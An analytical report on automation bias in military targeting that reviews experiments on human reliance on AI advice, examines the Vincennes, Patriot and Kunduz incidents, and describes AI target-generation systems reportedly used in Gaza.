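The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the NASA simulation, every student had ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal, so the experiment cannot show how more time would have affected their responses. In a separate experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people called on the automation significantly more often under time pressure, without a statistically significant change in how they solved the problem. Kahn and colleagues note that time limits, workload and stress can either worsen or reduce automation bias.

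In extreme cases, "bias" may be the wrong word for an operator's error. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept, even if contrary evidence was available. If an officer has twenty seconds per target, whoever set that pace, not the officer, chose to leave the film unwatched, and training the officer to be more vigilant would not change the pace.

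### From students to professionals

Most of the precise figures come from students who earned course credit and whose decisions put no one at risk, but professional pilots also make mistakes when an automated system misleads them. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

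In a 1992 fire simulation recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In later work by the same group, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make people more careful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This comparison came from a later analysis of the data, so it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

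The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing cues they had expected but that never appeared. After a strike, an officer may likewise sincerely report having seen confirmation that the screen never showed, so a recording of the display gives investigators better evidence than an interview.

Newer aids use machine learning and deal with more ambiguous information than a gauge with a red zone. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* because earlier reviews had concentrated on traditional computer aids. They describe over-reliance as a critical challenge in work with AI, including in healthcare, law and public administration. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong recommendations significantly reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience when they read mammograms.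 A 2017 review found automation bias in medical tasks where people had only one thing to do, so it can occur without multitasking.

This evidence suggests that people, including experts, still tend to follow wrong advice from newer aids. The evidence that silence and cueing have the same effects with current AI is weaker, because the mammogram result concerns recommendations that people could see, and a West Point experiment on strike decisions also tests how people respond to advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite contrary findings from research on algorithm aversion, in which people rejected an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even though it clearly outperformed human judgement.

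Targeting also differs from the simulations in ways that could reduce these errors. A planned strike can take days and passes through analysts, lawyers and a validation board. The second student in the NASA experiment added little protection, but both students had the same instruments, and one had calculations to do. A reviewer with other sources and the time to use them might well catch what the first officer missed. But if all the reviewers read the same folder, the system may have left out the same observation for all of them.

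The experiments also kept the evidence visible. When the aid failed to announce a gauge event, the gauge still moved into its red zone, and the results from students without the aid show that almost anyone watching would have noticed. If a targeting system filters out footage of a family, the operator loses the evidence as well as the alert.

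## Experiments on following advice about whom to strike

A system can also classify a target, for example by labeling an aircraft as hostile or the people in a building as civilians. Recent experiments have tested how people respond to such classifications, some with cadets who will soon command soldiers.

### Aircraft identification at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers, with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Both groups had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with the help of an adviser. The cadets did this in a survey in May 2025, and the civilians in an earlier survey across nine countries.

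Participants judged each aircraft by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, with immediate feedback on their answers. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds. The images partly obscured the features in the first five test rounds and completely hid one feature in the last five. After answering, participants usually received a second opinion and could then keep or change their answer.

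The researchers randomly assigned one of nine conditions in each round. Eight of them combined three choices: whether the adviser was an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still going on, and whether its opinion was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The researchers also randomized whether the adviser's opinion was right, so its description had no bearing on its accuracy.

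The researchers measured errors only when the advice came from the AI, and only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide to the features.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Followed wrong advice, estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
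| "Rejected" right advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include the rounds in which the advice was right, about half the total. The estimates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians cover only rounds with wrong advice. They come from a regression, a statistical model that here adjusts for differences such as age and sex. The unadjusted counts give similar rates. Cadets made 20 of these errors in roughly 260 rounds with wrong advice, or about 8 per cent, and civilians made 143 in roughly 800, or about 18 per cent. A commander who wants to know how often a wrong recommendation will mislead people needs the higher figures.

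Even those figures probably understate the cadets' advantage. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicted only people whose first answer was right, and the rest had no reason to switch. If participants had been as accurate in the test as in practice, wrong advice would have contradicted 77 of every 100 cadets and 52 of every 100 civilians. About 11 per cent of those cadets and 35 per cent of those civilians would have given up a right answer. These estimates are rough because the test was harder than the practice.

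The figures for algorithm aversion seem to count some participants as having rejected the AI's advice when they were right, received AI advice that matched their answer and kept it. This weakens the support for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from those figures, that participants were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. With 702 civilians completing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the participant's first answer. The comparison uses 1,592, so it does not seem to be limited to rounds where the advice contradicted that answer.

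This also makes it hard to tell whether cadets and civilians were equally averse, despite their similar percentages. If cadets' first answers were more often right, they had fewer mistakes for correct advice to fix. The researchers caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions makes cadets better at judging when to rely on an algorithm, although they acknowledge they cannot prove this. Some of the results fit this explanation. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Cadets were also more doubtful than the civilians that AI is generally more accurate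 than people.

In this experiment, though, the description was no guide to accuracy. Cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but a developer's unsupported claim of extensive testing might sway them in the same way.

A rival explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, and it makes sense for them to prefer an adviser that has supposedly been well tested, so it seems harsh to call this automation bias.

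The groups still differed after the regression adjusted for practice scores, and practice scores had no significant link with errors. This counts against the rival explanation but does not rule it out. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and skill can affect the result in opposite directions, because skilled participants have more right answers to give up but also more reason to stand by them.

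The same regression casts doubt on the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the civilians on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25), but neither this index nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. If the academy made cadets more careful, general training in decision-making may have mattered more than lessons about AI. The academy may also admit people who are already careful.

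The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which complicates the comparison between them. The researchers argue that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft by its wings does not depend on knowledge of technology, and because most people still know little about AI. But the experiment also measures how people respond to an AI's advice. The researchers accept that the spread of AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. Civilians might also have become more careful after three years of noticing chatbots' mistakes.

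The groups also differed in nationality and sex: all the cadets attended one American institution and 72 per cent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 per cent were men. Surveying civilian students in 2025 would have removed the difference in dates. To separate the effects of training from those of selection, researchers could test cadets when they arrive at the academy and again before they leave.

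The experiment gives good reason to doubt that results from the general public apply directly to soldiers. It is weaker evidence that training explains the difference, and the cadets' error rate is based on only 20 wrong switches.

### Errors when the adviser is silent

Kahn and colleagues point out that their design can measure commission errors but not omission errors. Participants could make an omission error only if they had a chance to act when the adviser was silent, but they could not change their answer in the condition without advice.

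Participants who had no advice also knew why, because they had read in the survey that their team could not reach them. A pilot looking at an empty map has no such explanation and may assume that the area is clear. As in the cockpit experiments, participants could still see the evidence, because every aircraft appeared on their screens.

The cadets' 8.3 per cent error rate is therefore no guide to how often they would overlook a family that a system had not flagged. Learning to reject false advice may not even help people notice what a system misses. When Skitka taught students about both kinds of error, the students followed fewer false instructions but missed just as many unannounced events.

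The five harder rounds hid one of the features, which brought them somewhat closer to filtering. Participants could not check whether the advice was right in these rounds, so the researchers excluded them from the error analysis. In the original survey, which included people of all ages, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, a small clue to how people treat advice they cannot check. People with less information have good reason to give advice more weight, but they cannot tell whether it is right.

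### Who follows an algorithm and who ignores it

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran that original survey with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. They expected the middle group to be like beginners in many fields, whose confidence grows faster than their competence.

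In the survey, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after an AI's advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

These percentages do not show who relied on AI appropriately, because a person can be wrong either to change an answer or to keep it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the least informed people as averse to AI and the best informed as balanced, even though the best informed changed their answers less often. Distinguishing balance from aversion requires knowing whether the changes improved the answers.

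Among people who did badly in practice and had little background in AI, only about half of the changes that affected accuracy replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The share was nearly 70 per cent among those who did badly but had the most background. This gives some support to the idea that informed people can use advice more selectively. But three-quarters of all respondents scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background, which runs from 0 to 1, so the estimate for the highest scores depends on relatively few people.

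People who did better in practice were less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice answer wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. When the advice came from a supposedly well-tested human analyst, the rate stayed at around 24 per cent regardless of practice scores.

Respondents generally preferred a well-tested human to a well-tested AI, but preferred an AI to a human if neither had finished testing. In the West Point comparison, by contrast, neither the cadets nor the young civilians responded significantly differently to human and AI advisers. Much of what looks like trust in machines may be a general willingness to take advice, and an officer who follows a wrong recommendation from software might also have followed it from a colleague.

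Neither survey is a good test of the aversion described in earlier research, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants received feedback on their own practice answers but did not see the AI's record. The results therefore cannot show whether an officer who has checked thirty false warnings about civilians would ignore the thirty-first, which a designer needs to know when choosing an alert threshold.

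### A robot's advice in simulated drone strikes

People followed bad advice far more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants imagined controlling an armed drone, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had as long as they liked to remember which symbol had been on it.

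After participants gave their first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. It had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was theirs. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile, but never learned who had been right.

In the laboratory experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before its advice to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed. In the online experiment, with 423 people, participants changed their identification in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. When people's initial answers are usually right, random disagreement mostly contradicts right answers, so following it greatly lowers accuracy.

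The robot's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, a life-size robot had no more influence than a projection of one. Online, participants changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a machine that gave its opinion only in a text box. A plain recommendation on a targeting screen could therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking robot.

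When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer and became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, although the robot's agreement was random and they had learned nothing about the image. In the warehouse example, an officer who already suspects that the building holds rockets could similarly become surer and see less reason to ask for more film. A study that counts only changed decisions would miss this effect.

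More reassuringly, people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. But this reluctance can only help if the operator has already seen some sign of civilians.

Holbrook's team counted only cases in which the robot disagreed, so the team's rates of 58 and 67 per cent are not directly comparable with the 8 and 18 per cent from the West Point comparison. The rough adjustment above also counts only disagreements, and it gives 11 per cent for cadets and 35 per cent for civilians, which still leaves a large gap.

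The most likely reason is that participants had less evidence in the drone task. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare visible features with a guide, but in the drone task they had only their memory of a symbol they had seen briefly. Their average confidence was about 55 per cent before they heard from the robot, and those who were less confident were more likely to give way. If this explanation is right, a system that removes the original evidence also makes its own advice harder to resist. However, the experiments differed in several other ways, including their samples and the robot's running commentary, so only a test that varies the evidence alone could confirm it.

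The drone task was not meant to model real targeting, in which professional analysts do not normally identify a target from a symbol they saw for less than a second. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, also criticizes earlier research on moral choices for mostly relying on brief interactions and leaving no room for intermediate options. An officer who doubts a recommendation can often ask for another hour of surveillance, but someone who must fire or withdraw at once has to act on one opinion or the other.

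The evidence is also mixed on whether a favourable view of AI makes people easier to mislead. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study with real and synthetic faces in which people with a positive view of AI seemed more likely to be misled. In the drone experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often, but they rated it afterwards and may have been justifying what they had done. Attitudes to AI did not predict errors at West Point. Commanders therefore have little basis for assuming that sceptical officers will resist wrong advice.

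### Advice when there is no right answer

Researchers can count mistakes when people identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, but the decision to attack a real target when civilians are at risk may also depend on how much harm a person considers acceptable. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Caspar and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of choice with military cadets who played drone operators. The cadets decided whether to attack based on the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They did this once without AI, once with an "aggressive" AI and once with a "conservative" one.

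The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult situations. Following such advice is harder to call an error than misidentifying a target, because two careful officers could disagree about the same attack. But a developer who makes a system more aggressive or more cautious can shift decisions about civilian lives without changing any facts on the screen. The designer's choice of alert threshold had a similar effect in the pilot example.

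Salatino and colleagues also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. An indirect measure, which does not rely on self-report, showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult situations. But the cadets rated their own responsibility lower when they worked with either AI than when they worked alone, so people can feel in control of an action and still feel less responsible for it.

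The conservative AI also reduced this feeling of responsibility, so the effect was not limited to cadets who could blame a machine for recommending an attack. A military that gives its officers a cautious system to protect civilians might still make them feel less responsible for the decision.

It is less clear whether feeling less responsible makes officers check less. The earlier cockpit experiments linked a feeling of accountability to more checking but did not show that one caused the other. Officers may also feel less responsible because the system leaves them less to decide. If it has already selected the target, the evidence and the recommended action, an officer's lower rating may accurately describe the job.

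## Three attacks with a public record of what operators saw

Unlike researchers running an experiment, investigators of a real attack have to reconstruct what operators saw from recordings, wreckage and memory, and armed forces rarely publish the results in detail. This section covers three exceptions, in which a US warship shot down an airliner in 1988, US missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and a US gunship attacked a hospital in 2015. The systems involved predate modern AI, but their operators also depended on machines for information they could not check by eye.

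### The airliner that seemed to be diving

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later, the ship hit the airliner with two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines a powerful radar with computers and displays, recorded the airliner's track on tape. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with what the crew said and reported.

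One row of the comparison covers identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or battery sends a radio query and a device on the aircraft replies with a code. Only military aircraft reply in Mode 2, while Mode 3 is used by both civilian and military aircraft.

| | Ship's recorded data | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode 3 only | Mode 2, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
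| Height at missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Leaving its route to attack |

The mistake about the aircraft's identity began when a crew member selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and queried it with a separate IFF device. The device picked up replies from one chosen distance, which an operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. Nobody adjusted it for almost 90 seconds, so it was still picking up replies from the airport while the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that the Mode 2 code it picked up could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew member announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached the label "F-14" to the airliner's symbol on the ship's large screens. The label stayed there even though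 the code did not appear in the Aegis tracking data.

The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers relied mainly on the large screens for visual information. The screens showed an aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number among about a dozen other items in a text read-out on each console. Rogers did not normally use the read-out because he thought his operators were better trained to interpret it, and he had set his own large screen to follow the gunboats.

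About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator told the officers over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending. His own read-out would have shown it climbing through about 12,000 feet. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an assault around the Fourth of July, so the crew had reasons to expect an attack.

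Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the distance, which others took for height, or may have confused the two figures on his read-out. The aircraft was then 15 to 10 nautical miles away and 11,000 to 13,000 feet up, so someone who heard "twelve", "eleven", "ten" could easily have thought they meant thousands of feet.

At least one report of the airliner at 7,800 feet came from its fall after the missile hit. A supervisor remembered seeing that height when the aircraft was 6 miles away, but the tapes show that the airliner reached it 33 seconds after the hit. The false speed may also have come from real data. Early in the flight, the system had changed the airliner's track number. About two minutes before launch, an operator called up the old number for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. This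 is close to the 445 knots that the crew reported, although it could be a coincidence.

The public heard the crew's version first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described a plane diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor.

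### Did the crew reject correct data?

When parts of Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame fell on sailors who had misread the radar data. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate a bias against automation. They argue that the Navy organised its Aegis crews to prefer human judgement, and that the crew failed to trust a system that was working correctly. Fogarty's findings partly support them, since he judged that Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

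But Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which overstates what the system did. Crowe, who reviewed the investigation for the US Department of Defense, noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that the ship's radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. Aegis had received a Mode 3 code, but a fighter could also have sent one. An operator entered the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone on the ship had decided it was an F-14. The correct output that the crew failed to use was therefore limited to the aircraft's rising altitude and the absence of a Mode 2 code.

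Crowe put more weight on the display. After seeing a mock-up of Aegis, he recommended that designers help captains separate crucial information from the rest, and that they look into showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The screen also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. The airliner was 3 to 4 miles from the centre, well within the airway, but Rogers thought that unusual for a commercial flight. Showing the airway's full width could have corrected him. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays.

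General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the existing display was good enough to prevent the error. Rogers's adviser on air threats had a read-out in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the height increasing. A single reading doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, but the coordinator believed that this one had reached 11,000 feet before it began to descend, so a figure above 12,000 should have made the adviser suspicious.

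The adviser told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He never looked at the machine's figure, so it is misleading to say he "rejected" it in favor of his colleague's report. If the word "climbing" had appeared next to the aircraft's symbol, he and Rogers would have seen the contradiction without searching for it. The display therefore explains the last half-minute better than distrust of automation does. The crew had also trusted a machine too readily when they labeled the aircraft an F-14, because they accepted a single reading from an IFF device that was still set to the airport.

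The correct height might not have saved the airliner. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive, because an attack was possible from the aircraft's actual height, and the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. Its pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening on the distress frequency. Even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been classed as "assumed hostile" by default.

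USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft. Its operators saw it climbing, at least two of them judged that it was a civilian flight, and the captain decided that it was not a threat. The available data could therefore support the right conclusion. However, Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying straight towards it.

### Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles

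The Patriot air-defence system shows operators more of its own conclusions than Aegis did. Its software classifies objects on the radar and displays the results as icons, as MIT Technology Review explains. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, records that the system had misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

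The Tornado case has the fuller public record. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a jet returning to its base in Kuwait that had just begun its descent. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many missile types from around the world, including some that Iraq was not known to have. The descending jet met these criteria. The battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile coming directly at them and had about one minute to decide.

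The crew checked the missile label by sending an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. They received no reply, which seemed to confirm the label, since a missile would not reply. But the software also used the lack of a reply as one of the characteristics for classifying missiles, so the check repeated part of the evidence behind the label instead of testing it independently.

The lack of an IFF reply was also weak evidence of a threat. The investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Its crew could have followed a procedure for flying without IFF if they had known about the fault. The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

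The battery also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The investigators thought better information would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the system would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

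The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that this approach suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine of enemy missiles and two of friendly aircraft. Patriot units therefore shot down a friendly aircraft on about one sortie in 20,000, but these cases made up 18 per cent of their engagements. Because real threats were rare, as on the pilot's long patrol, an operator who knew how seldom the system misclassified aircraft could still have greatly underestimated the chance that a particular missile symbol was wrong.

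According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, which meant the symbols could be wrong. Developers did not fully correct the problem in software updates, and operators' training did not cover it. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they largely did what the Army had taught them.

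According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and in that time some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined. The briefing also called for a way for air-defence controllers to speak directly to aircraft, which would have given the controllers evidence from outside the software.

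Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. The Tornado case is harder to call automation bias, because the battery's crew had very little contrary evidence; most of it was outside the battery or had never reached it. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with changes to software, displays and training, and better links between air-defence systems. The better links matter at least as much as the added control, because operators need independent evidence to use that control well.

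### The hospital that was not on the crew's map

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The organisation counted 42 dead. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November, and US Central Command released a redacted investigation report in April 2016.

The intended target was an Afghan intelligence service building a few hundred metres away, which the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, and Médecins Sans Frontières had sent its location to US officials only days before. But the gunship's crew had taken off in a hurry to help troops on the ground, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. During the flight, a communications failure stopped the aircraft from sending video or exchanging email and other electronic messages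 with headquarters, though the crew could still talk by radio.

The crew also believed that someone had fired a missile at the aircraft, so they moved further away, which made their targeting equipment less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, the sensors pointed at an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that matched the description from the ground and found the hospital. At night, they could not see any markings identifying it as a medical site.

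They therefore saw a real building that roughly fitted a verbal description, and nothing on their displays showed that it was protected. The building in Kunduz was on the no-strike list, but the people about to fire didn't have that entry. This differs from the warehouse example, where the clinic was missing from the list because nobody had entered it.

The crew had some evidence against their conclusion. After the gunship returned to its original orbit, the same coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew kept to the description. They had also seen no hostile activity at the hospital. This part of the error resembles the one on Vincennes, where the crew held to a belief they had already formed even though correct data were available on board.

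Headquarters had another chance to prevent the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the coordinates of the building they were going to hit, which were the hospital's. Staff at headquarters had the no-strike list but did not notice the match. The attack lasted about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières telephoned the military after roughly 12 minutes, but commanders did not realise the mistake until the firing had ended. Having the list aboard might not have prevented the attack either, unless someone had compared it with the target or software had marked the hospital on the crew's display.

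### Three failures that need different remedies

The incidents show three different failures: operators rejected or ignored correct data, accepted a wrong label, or lacked data they needed. Each can lead a person to approve an attack on the wrong target, but the same advice would not prevent all three.

If operators have correct data but don't use them, as with the airliner's height, relying more on the system would help. So would a display that shows the person deciding where the data contradict what operators believe. But more reliance makes errors more likely when the system supplies a wrong label, as Patriot did. Operators then need to see why the software chose the label, how often such labels are wrong under current conditions, and some evidence the software has not already used.

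Missing data are a different problem, because operators cannot supply them by trusting or doubting the screen. The gunship's crew could have studied their sensor images more carefully and still not have learned that the building was a hospital. But they could have known that they lacked a no-strike list, and a rule could have required them, before firing, to get one or have headquarters check the target against it. The Tornado's crew could not have applied such a rule, because nothing in the cockpit indicated that their IFF had failed.

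Each incident involved more than one of these failures. The crew of Vincennes accepted a wrong label before they overlooked the correct height. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong label partly because they lacked codes and a wider air picture, and the gunship's crew set aside correct coordinates after leaving without the list. The distinction is therefore more useful when applied to each piece of information than to a whole incident. If a navy summed up the Vincennes case as distrust of automation, it might teach its crews to trust their equipment more, which would not address the misread IFF device.

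To make the distinction, investigators have to know what was on each person's screen as well as what was in the computer. Even the unusually complete record from Vincennes lacks some of this information. The tapes held the airliner's track and many of the operators' actions, but Fogarty's team could not extract the data from the Aegis display system. The team also could not determine which actions Rogers and his adviser had taken at their consoles, and had to rely largely on testimony from a crew whose memories the tapes had already contradicted.

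## Target lists and civilian estimates in Gaza

Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day, and Gaza's health authorities now count more than 73,000 Palestinians killed. Investigators of the Vincennes case had tapes recorded by the ship's system, while for Gaza the public has accounts from officers who mostly withheld their names, some lectures and data from the Israeli military, and the military's replies.

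The fullest account of the software is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described how the army chose people to bomb, mainly in the first weeks of the war. Some of them said that by the time of publication the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for strikes on homes.

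### People, buildings and a signal

According to the officers, Lavender rates almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns from data on known members and looks for other people with similar traits. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book in 2021 about a similar "target machine". His examples of telling traits include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

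Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks that Lavender relies on "positive unlabeled learning", a method that a Unit 8200 officer described in a 2023 presentation on finding "new terrorists". In this method, some people in the data are labelled "militant" and everyone else is unlabelled, so the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from. A civil defence worker who often phones Hamas officials for his job may resemble a militant in the data.

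The officer receives the name of someone the software rated highly enough to list. Officers said they did not have to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. The mistakes they described included choosing people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Without the raw intelligence, an officer cannot tell such a person from a rocket engineer on the list.

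The Gospel proposes buildings as targets. According to the military's account in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the system combines intelligence and directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups. Human Rights Watch found less information about how the Gospel works than about how Lavender does. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that in the May 2021 operation "the machine produced 100 targets in one day", compared with about 50 per year previously. His figure counts proposed targets, and how thoroughly analysts could check them depends on how many analysts there were.

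Where's Daddy tracks people already on a list and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. A source told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

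The alert concerns one person, so it doesn't cover who else is in the house. It may also be wrong about that person, because the software follows a phone. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary based on interviews with 24 unnamed Israeli military insiders, a soldier recalls a strike on an apartment whose owner had gone out and left his phone behind. The owner's two young daughters were at home, and the soldier says both died. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), which recounts the case, does not name the software involved. Officers in the film also describe listening in through children's phones. According to The Straits Times' *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, they said the words "daddy's home" were enough to trigger a strike.

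### What a cut-off leaves for the officer to decide

+972 Magazine's sources said that in earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill someone at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, then find out where he lived and when he was there. When a system rates people instead, someone sets a cut-off and everyone rated above it becomes a candidate target. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also stressed that people make the decisions.

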